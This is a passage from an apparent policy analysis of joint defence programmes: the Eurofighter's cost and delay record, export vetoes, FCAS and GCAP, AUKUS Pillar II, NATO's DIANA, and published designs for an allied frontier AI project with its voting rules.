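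The four countries that remained still had different priorities. In January 1986 the companies told them that the aircraft would weigh 10.5 tonnes if it met the full military requirement, well above the 9.75 tonnes the countries had agreed in Turin. Britain was prepared to relax the weight limit to get the performance it wanted, while West Germany treated the limit as a way to control costs. West Germany was also interested in adapting an existing American radar, whereas Britain preferred a new European one.

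### Cost, delay and smaller orders

By 2010 Britain expected to pay more than planned for far fewer aircraft. The figures below are from the National Audit Office, except the cost per aircraft, which is the combined development and production cost divided by the number of aircraft.

| | Original approval | Position in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost to Britain | £3.2 billion | £6.7 billion |
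| Production cost to Britain | £13.5 billion | £13.5 billion |
| Aircraft for Britain | 232 | 160 |
| Cost per aircraft | £72 million | £126 million |
| First delivery to the RAF | December 1998 | June 2003 |

The cost per aircraft rose by 75%. Production stayed within budget only because Britain bought 72 fewer aircraft, so a development bill that had more than doubled was spread over a smaller fleet. By 2011 the four partners had contracted for 472 aircraft, down from the 620 they had first agreed. *PAC slams MoD's failure to control Typhoon costs* (Smulian, 2011) reported that British MPs on the Public Accounts Committee accused the defence ministry of "an overall failure to control defence spending".

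It is less clear how much of this came from collaboration. Total development and production costs rose by £3.5 billion. The auditors attributed £2.2 billion of that to inefficient joint management, obligations to partners, rigid workshare and difficult technology, but could not separate these causes. About £1 billion more was mostly the cost of capital from delays, and £332 million went on changes to the aircraft's equipment.

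Problems with the collaborative arrangements caused 22 of the Eurofighter's 54 months of delay. The other 32 came from the technology, which was harder to manage because the work was divided among the partners. Consultants found that the aircraft cost about as much to produce as comparable ones, so part of the apparent cost overrun arose because the ministry's original estimates were too low.

The need for agreement continued to slow the programme after the aircraft entered service. By 2008–09 the RAF was flying its Typhoons for 10,000 hours a year, while each of the other three air forces flew fewer than 4,000. Britain also had a more urgent need for the aircraft to attack ground targets. It upgraded its earliest Typhoons for this role on its own, between June 2004 and July 2008, at a cost of £119 million. The equivalent upgrade for the next batch required all four partners to agree on matters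 such as the use of test aircraft. Britain first asked industry for it in April 2005 and expected delivery to begin in June 2012, at a cost of £445 million. The second upgrade was larger, so the comparison is imperfect, but the auditors blamed slow joint decisions for part of the wait.

Joint support contracts had similar problems. By August 2010, 70% of the spare parts Britain had ordered for a deployment to the Falkland Islands had arrived on time, 18% had arrived late and 12% had not arrived. The contract had no penalty for late delivery. RAF crews took parts from some Typhoons to keep others flying, and shortages contributed to a 13% shortfall in flying hours in 2009–10. The RAF then concentrated its training on air defence, which left only eight pilots able to carry out ground attacks in the Typhoon, and temporarily grounded five other pilots. Britain's national contracts with BAE Systems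 and Rolls-Royce largely met their targets over the same period.

Britain could pay for its own Eurofighter upgrade and hire its own companies to maintain the aircraft, a degree of control that no F-35 partner has. But it also had the most to lose from waiting, and its larger fleet and heavier use gave it no extra weight in joint decisions. The auditors still considered joint procurement a sensible way to reduce costs, provided that the partners could make decisions quickly and cheaply.

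### How much does a joint programme save?

Governments accept these difficulties mainly to share the cost of development. Designing and testing a fighter costs the same whether a country buys 160 or 232 of them, so each partner saves money by paying for part of a joint design instead of all of its own. But the joint design costs more in total than a national one would, because it has to satisfy more requirements and pass through more committees.

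Cost estimators use a rule of thumb for joint development called the square root rule. If one country would pay D to develop an aircraft alone, n partners together pay D × √n, or D ÷ √n each if they share the cost equally. If a national programme would cost 100, two partners would pay 141 in total, or about 71 each, and four would pay 200, or 50 each. Each new partner lowers the others' costs, but by less than the previous one did.

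The National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) found five programmes for which the British defence ministry had estimated both a joint and a national cost, and these estimates fit the rule closely. The table sets the cost of a national programme at 100. Its last two columns show the rule's prediction and what each partner would pay if the partners split the estimated joint cost equally.

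| Programme | Partners | Estimated joint cost | Square root rule | Equal share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 | 49.0 |
| New-generation frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 | 59.7 |
| Tornado strike aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 | 53.7 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 | 71.5 |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 | 70.5 |

Five estimates are weak support for a general rule. They are forecasts the ministry made when it approved each programme, and nobody built the national alternatives that would show whether they were right. If officials used the rule to produce the estimates, the close fit would only show that they had applied it correctly. Estimators also have a competing formula, and there is too little data to tell which is better. The rule is useful as a guide to how much each partner's bill falls and the total bill rises.

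On these figures, Britain expected its 33% share of the Eurofighter's development to cost about 65% as much as developing a national aircraft. Development ended up costing more than twice the amount first approved, but a British fighter might have gone over budget too.

The auditor's reports also differ on how well the ministry anticipated the cost of cooperation. In 2001 the National Audit Office concluded that cooperation explained only 2% of a £1.3 billion net overrun on joint development programmes, because the ministry had largely allowed for the extra cost in advance. Ten years later it found that the ministry had failed to anticipate how much the Eurofighter's joint arrangements would add to costs. The earlier finding came from a survey of project managers, and the later one grouped collaboration with technical difficulty, so neither isolates the cost of working with partners.

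The evidence on delay is also mixed. In the 2001 survey, 36 joint programmes were running an average of 28 months late, and project managers attributed 11 of those months to cooperation. The most common causes were weak industrial arrangements and slow approval by partner governments. But Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that having more partners lengthens development. Their data were limited, and their results are averages across many kinds of project, so a particular project could still face serious delays.

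Production offers smaller savings. Consultants to the auditors estimated that the cost of each unit falls by up to 10% every time output doubles. Making 620 Typhoons instead of 232 is nearly one and a half doublings, which should cut the cost of each aircraft by up to 14%. But the consultants estimated that joint programmes achieve only about half the usual economies of scale, which would reduce the maximum saving to about 7%. Partners lose the rest by splitting work to match each country's payments and by running several production lines.

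Partners can also raise one another's costs by changing their plans. In 1993 Germany cut its order for COBRA, a joint artillery-locating radar, from 28 systems to 5. The cut would have raised the production cost of each system by 25%, and the partners spent 42 months renegotiating and obtaining new approvals.

Governments accept some of the inefficiency deliberately, to support their own industries. Italian and German officials cited the Tornado as a successful joint programme because it had helped their industries. The Typhoon directly supported about 8,600 British jobs, according to a government estimate. A defence ministry that wants the cheapest aircraft may therefore judge the same programme differently from a government that wants factories at home.

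### How one partner can block another's exports

A Typhoon contains parts from all four partner countries, so each government can block a partner's export by refusing to license the parts made in its own country. The most important case concerned Saudi Arabia, which agreed in 2007 to buy 72 Typhoons from Britain. To speed up the sale, Britain diverted 24 aircraft it had ordered for the RAF.

In March 2018 Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent for another 48 Typhoons. That October, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Germany, where the Saudi role in Yemen's war was already controversial, stopped approving arms exports to Saudi Arabia and held up the sale for about five years. Chancellor Olaf Scholz was still ruling out an early decision in July 2023.

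The war in Gaza changed the German view. The Houthi movement in Yemen began firing missiles towards Israel, and Saudi Arabia intercepted some of them. In January 2024 Annalena Baerbock, the German foreign minister, said during a visit to Israel that Saudi Arabia was contributing to Israel's security and that Germany would no longer oppose the sale. Until then, a German government that thought the sale was wrong could block it. Britain wanted the orders for its factories but could not outvote Germany, so it had to wait for German policy to change.

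### FCAS and GCAP

Two groups of countries have since set out to build the next generation of combat aircraft. France, Germany and Spain are partners in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), planned as a crewed fighter, accompanying drones and a data network linking them. Dassault leads the work on the fighter, and Airbus is its main partner. Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in 2022, aiming to have an aircraft in service by 2035.

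FCAS gives Dassault the title of leader but not control. Dassault has one third of the work on the fighter, and the German and Spanish arms of Airbus have the rest. In 2025 Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, complained publicly that his company could not lead if it could not choose its suppliers, while Airbus and its supporters in Germany resisted giving Dassault more power. France also needs an aircraft that can fly from a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany needs neither capability. The dispute closely resembles the one that ended French participation in the Eurofighter.

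GCAP is closer to a consortium of equals. In December 2023 the three governments signed a treaty that created a permanent international organisation to manage the programme. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, the joint venture that will design the aircraft. Japan's strict limits on arms exports could have given it a veto like Germany's, so in March 2024 its cabinet changed the rules to allow sales of the new fighter to other countries, subject to approval in each case.

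GCAP's leaders also hope to avoid the Eurofighter's delays. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2024 that they planned to run the programme differently and much faster, and to fix the aircraft's detailed requirements as late as possible so that the design could change. He cautioned against using earlier joint programmes to predict its cost. The Eurofighter's founders had similar hopes. In 1985 the top official at the British defence ministry urged Heseltine to learn from the Tornado by avoiding changes in requirements, giving the main contractor more responsibility and using fixed prices where possible. Although they own GCAP equally, its three governments must still agree when their needs or budgets change.

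Combining the two programmes would share development costs among six countries instead of three. The Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending* warns that six partners would find it harder to agree than three, and that each country would want a share of the advanced technology and its own flight-test centre and assembly line. The partners would also have to choose one design, and France and Britain both have companies that expect to lead.

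## What have AUKUS Pillar II and NATO's DIANA delivered?

The F-35 and Eurofighter programmes each committed their partners to one aircraft for decades, and the partners argued mostly about who would design, build and sell it. The members of AUKUS Pillar II and DIANA have promised one another much less. By late 2026 they had made it easier to trade defence technology, jointly tested equipment, and given companies modest contracts and grants. They had not built a large system together, and Pillar II's first joint project was not due to deliver anything until 2027.

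### Six technologies and three budgets

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Pillar I will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers technologies that the three armed forces could use sooner. The Australian Department of Defence lists six areas: quantum technology, AI and autonomy, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, and hypersonic weapons and defences against them. Two more workstreams apply to all six areas, including one on innovation that runs competitions for companies.

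Pillar II has no common budget and no prime contractor like Lockheed Martin on the F-35. Each government pays for its own work and buys through its own procurement system. In Australia the money comes from the Integrated Investment Program, the defence department's main plan for buying equipment. David Nockels, who leads the Australian side of the work, said in *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*, a June 2026 briefing for companies, that people often ask him where the Pillar II contracts are. He said few contracts will be for Pillar II alone, because its technologies reach the forces through ordinary defence purchases. In his view, too many innovation programmes have struggled because they were run separately from the people who would use the results.

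That is a sensible reason, but the arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to add up what the three countries spend on Pillar II. It also means that a joint idea survives only if all three include it in their national plans.

The competitions give some idea of Pillar II's scale. In February 2025 two Australian companies won contracts worth a little over A$8 million in total for electronic warfare technology. A second competition, on communicating with and controlling undersea vehicles, attracted more than 275 submissions from the three countries. Three Australian companies received just over A$6 million. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*, Britain chose four suppliers, one of them American, to share £3 million.

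### Trade without licences, and the list of exceptions

The partners' most concrete achievement is a change to export law. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) normally require companies to get a State Department licence before sending American weapons, parts or technical know-how abroad, a requirement that F-35 suppliers in partner countries also struggled with. In December 2023 the United States passed a law allowing an exemption for defence trade with Australia and Britain, and the exemption took effect on 1 September 2024. Both countries made matching changes to their own rules.

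The State Department published the final version of the licence exemption in the Federal Register (2025). A company needs no licence if everyone involved in a transfer is an approved user and the goods stay within the three countries. American companies qualify by registering with the State Department. British and Australian organisations must pass a review by their own government and accept American compliance terms. After companies complained that the geographical limit was too tight for forces deployed overseas, the department added a separate exemption for some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces.

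More than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined the exemption scheme by December 2025. Nockels reported in June 2026 that Australian companies had used it to export more than A$460 million of goods and technology, and had given notice of nearly 2,500 transfers. Companies are using the exemption, but the figures don't measure how much of the trade is new, because some of these goods would have been exported with a permit anyway.

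The exemption does not apply to items on the Excluded Technology List. The list includes some classified military electronics and many items covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement to limit the spread of missiles. It also includes certain anti-tamper devices that are not already installed in the equipment they protect. These devices stop an opponent from taking a captured weapon apart to learn how it works. The State Department compared three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain with the list and found that it would have excluded about 18% of them. Officials processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, within the legal deadlines of 30 or 45 days.

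The list affects a minority of requests and adds about two and a half weeks to each. But a count of requests gives a routine spare part the same weight as a new missile design. The excluded items are the ones Washington considers most sensitive, and probably the ones an advanced weapons programme most needs to exchange. One respondent told the department that an entry covering submersible vessels would disrupt work under both pillars of AUKUS. The department kept the entry, saying it still needed to review such transfers to protect critical technology.

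Each country also keeps its own excluded list. Officials have tried to align the three lists but do not expect them to match completely, because each is based on its own country's laws.

The exemption also leaves Washington in control of what happens to American technology later. A British company that receives an American part without a licence needs American authorisation to send it to a fourth country. The same rule covers equipment that a British or Australian company makes from American technical data received under the exemption. Advice can also require a licence. A respondent described a case in which Australia's defence department hires an American company to advise it on a classified electronic system, using only Australian information. The State Department confirmed that this advice would need a licence if the service itself counted as classified, because it wants a say in how Americans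 use their know-how abroad.

In Singapore in May 2026, the three defence ministers promised to take practical steps to narrow the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). They had just chosen payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles as their first joint project, and Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that the list covers classified payloads for these vehicles and techniques that make them harder to detect. Unless the list changes, the most sensitive part of the project may need ordinary licences.

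American officials have since loosened some related rules. From 19 October 2026, certain uncrewed undersea vehicles that weigh up to 8,000 pounds (about 3.6 tonnes) and have only basic navigation fall under less strict export controls instead of ITAR, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). This change helps with the vehicles more than with what they carry. A rule proposed on 1 October would go further and replace a broad control on equipment for military submersibles with a narrower one, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List*. The State Department also plans a general licence that would clear certain shipments to highly trusted governments in advance, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*. Rules on missile technology are harder to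 loosen, and Nockels said that Australian officials were lobbying the US Congress for a change in the next annual defence bill.

Export control is only one of the barriers. At an industry forum in July 2026, companies and officials also discussed differing cybersecurity standards, security clearances and the difficulty of moving staff between countries, according to the British defence industry association ADS (2026).

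### What the AI trials shared and showed

The AUKUS partners held their first joint AI trial at Upavon in southern England on 28 April 2023. The three countries' AI-equipped machines worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time, according to the U.S. Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*. During the trial, the partners exchanged AI models and retrained models with fresh data while the aircraft were in the air.

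Exchanging models is a significant step. No F-35 partner has received the aircraft's source code, whereas at Upavon each government let its partners use AI that it had helped to create. The governments said they also shared the data behind the models. But in the announcement they did not say how sensitive the models were, whether each country kept copies of its partners' models, or how many targets the swarm found or missed. The trial therefore showed that the three countries could connect their systems and exchange models, but not how well the models worked.

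In the second trial, during Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A, a submarine-hunting patrol aircraft already in service. P-8As drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines and radio what they hear back to the crew. The algorithms analysed data from the sonobuoys of all the AUKUS countries.

The Australian Department of Defence says that the algorithms let the forces locate and identify enemy submarines faster than human operators could alone. It has not published the times, the number of correct detections or the number of false alarms to support this claim. False alarms matter because chasing them takes up a crew's time and uses up sonobuoys. The department described the flight as the first of its kind and did not say that the algorithms had entered regular use.

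Other trials tested whether the three forces could operate one another's machines. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. Later, staff at a control centre in Australia operated Excalibur, a large British undersea vehicle, while it was in British waters. At Talisman Sabre the partners also ran jointly developed AI models on air, land and sea vehicles in simulated attacks on an amphibious landing. During a March 2026 exercise on Salisbury Plain in England, a shared command post let the partners exchange sensor data almost immediately.

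The models in these trials did narrow jobs, such as picking out a target or sorting underwater sounds, and none was a frontier model. A partner that shares a submarine-detection model reveals sensitive information about how it recognises submarines, but it does not hand over a system that could be used for thousands of other tasks. The trials are good evidence that three close allies can agree to share narrow military AI, but much weaker evidence about whether they would share copies of their most capable general-purpose models.

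### The first signature project

AUKUS Pillar II had no flagship project for almost five years. On 30 May 2026 the defence ministers, Pete Hegseth of the United States, Richard Marles of Australia and John Healey of Britain, announced one in Singapore. The three countries will develop sensors, weapons and other payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, along with systems that help the vehicles work together. They plan to begin deliveries in 2027.

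According to the UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), each country will start by developing its own payloads, with a different military purpose from those of its partners. All payloads must fit the other countries' vehicles, so that each partner can buy what the others have made. The three will develop and produce payloads jointly only after this stage. They are not designing a common vehicle, but they plan common standards and control systems so that their forces can operate together more easily. They want the project to help them guard seabed infrastructure, hunt submarines, carry out surveillance and strikes, and move supplies.

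This plan allows the partners to promise delivery within about a year. Nockels said that Australia will concentrate on payloads it was already considering for its own forces and will use companies it already works with. The first deliveries will therefore be largely national products that meet a common standard. They could still be very useful, since a navy could load a British sensor on an Australian vehicle without special adaptation. But they will not show whether the three countries can design something together. France left the Eurofighter project at the joint design stage.

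Healey committed more than £150 million of British money to the project, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). Marles said the three countries were putting "real money" behind it, though neither he nor Hegseth gave a figure in those remarks. By 2010, Britain expected to spend £6.7 billion on developing the Typhoon, about 45 times the amount Healey committed.

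### Was Pillar II too broad and too slow?

*Impact and effort* (2026), a policy brief from Australia's United States Studies Centre, reports a growing view among experts and industry that AUKUS Pillar II was a "solution in search of a problem". Critics thought its agenda was too large to produce the quick results governments had promised. Some current and former officials wanted to narrow its eight workstreams, at least for a time, to a specific project or mission.

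The brief itself is milder. It credits the governments with progress on export rules, competitions and joint exercises, but recommends that they start with a military problem and look for technology that is nearly ready. It suggests that the partners mass-produce cheap autonomous weapons to offset China's larger forces, following the model of the Pentagon's Replicator initiative. It also suggests connecting Pillar II to an American network that combines battlefield data for commanders in the Pacific, and holding a competition for ways to supply forces under attack.

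Healey accepted much of the criticism. "We talked too much and delivered too little," he said in Singapore, adding that the three current governments had changed this. But Nockels rejected the claim that Pillar II had delivered nothing in five years and said that much of its work is classified. The examples he could discuss in public included the P-8A flight, the first joint hypersonic test flight, a comparison of quantum clocks for navigation and a large exercise in late 2025 that tried out about 30 technologies from industry. He concluded that the partners were developing advanced capabilities faster than any of them could alone.

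His list refutes the strongest version of the criticism, because the partners have done something. But almost every military item on it is a test, a trial or an exercise, and a ministry can hold many of those without equipping a single unit. The claim about speed is harder to judge, since nobody knows how quickly Australia or Britain would have developed the same technology on their own. Secrecy may be hiding either better results or disappointing ones.

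The choice of a narrower project suggests that the governments also thought the original scope was too broad. The signature project is for undersea warfare and has what the critics asked for: a particular mission, a date and, in Britain's case, a budget.

### From a DIANA challenge to a military buyer

NATO leaders agreed in 2021 to create DIANA, the alliance's start-up accelerator, and it launched its first three challenges in 2023. Each of NATO's 32 members has a representative on DIANA's board, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). The board reports to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body.

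A company starts by responding to a challenge, a military problem for which DIANA has publicly invited solutions. DIANA's charter permits a challenge only if several allies, or NATO itself, are likely to adopt the results. The product should also have a civilian market, which is supposed to keep the company in business during the years it can take to get a defence order.

According to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), a successful applicant to DIANA signs an agreement and receives €100,000 in full about 30 days later. The money is a grant, so the company gives up no shares. For the next six months it attends a programme at an accelerator site, usually at a university or research centre, where it gets advice from scientists, investors and people who buy or use military equipment. It can also try out its product at one of DIANA's test centres, and DIANA may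 pay for the tests.

The companies then compete for a place in the next stage, which brings up to €300,000 more. In 2024 DIANA paid this in two halves, and the second half depended on meeting agreed milestones. During this stage a company demonstrates its product further, looks for investors and works with potential users on how they might adopt it.

DIANA introduces companies to armed forces and ministries, but it cannot make them buy. A national government or a NATO body has to fund the purchase and sign the contract. Nockels hopes to avoid this gap between introduction and purchase in Australia by tying Pillar II technologies to purchases the department has already planned.

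### From 150 companies to 15

DIANA's 2026 programme was its largest so far. It received more than 3,600 proposals and chose 150 companies, or about 4%. The companies came from 24 NATO countries and worked on ten challenges, including communications under jamming, autonomous vehicles, energy supply and medical resilience, according to NATO DIANA (2025). The programme started in January 2026 with 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres.

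By September, 15 companies had reached DIANA's Mission Track, the stage meant to bring products into military use. Five joined in June and ten in August. NATO DIANA (2026) confirms that all 15 come from the 2026 cohort, so one in ten of its 150 companies advanced. They are based in ten countries, and their products range from cybersecurity and biotechnology to uncrewed vehicles and space. Places were competitive, so the other 135 products did not necessarily fail.

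DIANA's grants are small. First grants of €100,000 to 150 companies would cost €15 million, and a further €300,000 for each of the 15 would bring the total to €19.5 million. Britain paid far more, £119 million, to adapt its earliest Typhoons for ground attack. DIANA can afford to support many companies whose products never enter service, and it needs only a few successes to justify the cost. But €400,000 would cover little of the cost of developing drones or satellites, and very little of the computing power that large AI models require.

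Evidence of military adoption is thin. DIANA said in September that the 15 companies were already working with armed forces and the defence industry and were trying to expand across NATO, but it did not name a force that had bought one of their products. Its acting managing director, Jyoti Hirani-Driver, described the task as helping companies to "turn their innovations into operational advantage", which implies that the advantage is still to come. It would be unfair to expect large orders within months of a company joining the Mission Track, but companies from the 2023 and 2024 programmes have had longer. The fairest test of DIANA would be how many of those companies now have a production contract, with whom, and for how much.

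### What the auditors found

DIANA spent €24.5 million in 2024, up from €9.4 million in 2023. In 2024 it awarded 74 grants of €100,000, ten of €300,000 and about €1 million for testing, a total of roughly €11.4 million. NATO's auditors approved the final accounts and found no sign that DIANA had used funds improperly, but they found weaknesses in how it tracked its grants.

DIANA paid the grants in advance, did not require companies to account for their spending, and had no audit clause in its agreements. Companies did have to report on their technical progress, partly by assessing themselves. The rules for testing money were stricter, but DIANA did not enforce them. It was supposed to see proof that a company had paid the test centre, but it had on file only the companies' own invoices to DIANA, which matched the agreed amounts. The auditors warned that these gaps raised the risk of waste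 or fraud. They recommended financial reports, a right to inspect companies' records, and payment in instalments.

They also criticised DIANA for breaking some of NATO's recruitment rules and for listing, in the first version of its accounts, about €10 million in loan money that it had never received. DIANA corrected the error before the final version.

DIANA has a case for keeping paperwork light, since a start-up with a handful of staff may not apply for €100,000 if it needs an accountant to claim it. Its charter also deliberately gives managers freedom to work quickly. The auditors accepted this flexibility as legitimate but said it had to stay within NATO's financial rules. The problems they found also make it harder to learn from DIANA, because a programme that does not check how companies spend grants, and relies partly on their own accounts of their progress, will struggle to show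 that its money made the difference when one later succeeds.

### The NATO Innovation Fund

A company that outgrows DIANA's grants may be able to turn to the NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund that a group of allies set up in 2022. The fund plans to invest in start-ups whose technology has defence and security uses over 15 years, an average of about €67 million a year. Unlike a grant, venture capital gives the investor a share of the company, and the investor hopes to profit when the company grows.

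The NATO Innovation Fund has 24 of NATO's 32 members, and the United States, Canada and France are among the eight that have not joined. The fund gives priority to companies that have been through DIANA and have their headquarters in a participating country, so an American company can win a DIANA grant but does not get this priority for further funding. Governments that want a larger role than grants allow have therefore ended up in a smaller group, without the alliance's richest member.

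It is too early to judge the fund by its returns. Venture capital funds usually lose money on many investments and depend on a few that do very well, which can take ten years or more to appear. Even a profitable fund might do little for defence if its best companies earned their money from civilian customers.

### Why neither programme has had a Eurofighter-style dispute

The AUKUS partners share rules, test sites, data and some task-specific AI models. NATO's members share the cost of small grants and the use of test centres. Neither programme has pooled its members' money to develop one large system, and this has spared them the disputes that troubled the fighter programmes. They have no workshare to renegotiate when a government cuts its order, and no production line that depends on a partner staying interested. Removing Turkey from the F-35 programme forced the United States to find new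 suppliers for the whole fleet, whereas if a country left DIANA, the others would lose some test centres and applicants.

The members also gain less than F-35 partners, which can fly a stealth fighter that they probably could not have built alone. A government that has paid into DIANA has no claim on the resulting products, because the companies own them, and it must buy what it wants like any other customer. In the AUKUS signature project, each country will similarly own the first payloads it makes and sell them to the others.

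The signature project's later phase will be a harder test, because once engineers from three countries work on the same payload, their governments will have to decide who owns the design, which factories build it and who may approve its sale to a fourth country. In its fact sheet, the UK Government promises joint development and production but doesn't explain how the partners will settle these questions. American export law already provides part of the answer, because it gives Washington a say over any payload that contains American technology.

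## What would a frontier AI project copy from these programmes, and what would not carry over?

Three published designs for a joint AI project draw on international programmes of this kind, but they divide control differently. Haydn Belfield's design copies the F-35 programme and leaves the decisions to the United States. William MacAskill's gives the United States most of the votes but lets its allies jointly block the largest decisions. The third, by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, does not include the United States.

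### An F-35 partnership for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI". Its members would include the United States and friendly democracies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Companies would also join, including the chip firms Nvidia and TSMC and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they would build very large clusters of AI chips and train frontier models on them.

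Other writers have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, which governments built together because small countries could no longer afford accelerators on their own. Belfield accepts the comparison on cost but not on security. CERN's work has little military use, so it can include adversaries, whereas a rival inside an AI project could steal something of great military value. He therefore prefers the F-35 programme as a model, because Washington leads it, a private company runs the work and allies pay to join at different levels.

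The partnership would grow in five phases. In the first, the governments agree on a pilot project, choose its site and private partners, and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since companies will already have ordered the current one. In the second, they build a cluster and train one frontier model, testing it for dangers before, during and after training. In the third, if the pilot goes well, they decide roughly every one or two years whether to pay for another generation. In the fourth, chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so that private and national projects join it or settle for smaller models. The fifth adds agreements with adversaries, whom Belfield would keep out of the project itself.

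The early phases resemble the F-35's separate agreements for demonstration, development and production. The fourth phase has no counterpart in the F-35 or Eurofighter programmes. Neither asked its members to give up building other aircraft, and Britain and Italy belong to both.

Belfield considers three ways of sharing decisions: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. Each could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects Washington to decide after notifying or consulting the others. Allies would influence Washington through the terms they agree before joining, the concerns they raise later and the threat to leave.

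The F-35 programme suggests that threatening to leave gives a partner some leverage, but not much. Britain made the threat in 2006 and won a promise of operational sovereignty without getting the source code. Turkey is the only partner that has left, and Washington removed it. But some allies would have more leverage in an AI project. The Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC have roles in the chip supply chain that China has failed for decades to fill with its own firms. Britain and Canada would mainly bring researchers, who can move to California. Belfield also thinks the East Asian members' leverage would be limited, because they rely on the United States to defend them against China.

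The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Members could connect to a copy of the finished model that the partnership runs centrally (hosted access). Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it locally. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would check that no licensee copied the weights or retrained the model to give it dangerous abilities. This would seriously restrict defence ministries, because the inspectors would probably prohibit some of the abilities they want, such as breaking into an enemy's networks.

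### Belfield's ranking and his price

Belfield ranks the allied partnership, private companies and a purely American project on seven qualities. The table groups together qualities with the same ranking.

| Qualities | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse | Allied | Private | National |
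| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These rankings are his own judgement. He gives reasons for them but no measurements, and notes that the field has no consensus on the matter. The allied option ranks first on five qualities, but ranks do not show how large the differences are. The option can also offer safety or peace only if the project starts.

Belfield's ranking is also in some tension with the rest of his plan. He expects an allied project to be safer and harder to misuse partly because it includes several decision-makers, yet he expects one government to make the decisions. He answers that consultation is itself a check, because Washington would have to produce evidence, show it to allies and keep most of them roughly content, which a secret national project would not have to do. Consultation would probably slow a reckless decision, but it would do less to stop a determined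 one, as partners found when the United States withheld the F-35's source code.

Belfield also uses the F-35 as a benchmark for cost. He puts its "initial R&D cost" at $400 billion and compares that to the cost of building and running a cluster that could train a model with thousands of times the computing GPT-4 used. But that figure appears to be the acquisition cost, which includes buying the aircraft. GAO reports that the 2012 estimate for total acquisition was $395.7 billion, of which only $55.2 billion was for development. Even in 2026, the Pentagon put research and development at $106.6 billion out of $536.2 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. Belfield is right that the lifetime cost is in the trillions. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a current estimate of about $1.93 trillion.

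The F-35 partners shared only the cost of development, and each then bought its own jets. Together they promised about $4.5 billion, or 13.7% of the development cost. A training cluster is a shared cost from the start. If allies paid 13.7% of a $400 billion cluster, they would owe about $55 billion, roughly twelve times as much. The programme is good evidence that allies will put a few billion dollars into an American-led project, but much weaker evidence that they would put in tens of billions.

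### MacAskill's treaty and the two-thirds rule

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up to run communications satellites. His note for Forethought includes a draft treaty in plain English, and he expects many of its details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later.

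The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any other model using more than a set amount of computing. Half its computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres.

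Votes are based on equity, meaning each investor's share of the project. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each if they split it equally. The draft reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23%, but only countries can vote.

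Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions, including choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes. How easily Washington could reach two thirds depends on who buys the outside share. If *V* is the number of equity points that carry votes, the American share of the vote is 52 ÷ *V*, which is at least two thirds when *V* is 78 or less.

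| Assumption | Points that carry votes | American share | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of the outside 23% | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy all of it, and countries in good standing have no vote | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The second row assumes that no country buys any of the outside share. If countries bought just two of the 23 points, the American share would fall to 65.8% and Washington would need one more founder on its side. But the organisation would sell the outside share in stages, and only 77 points would exist before the first sale. If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would start with two thirds.

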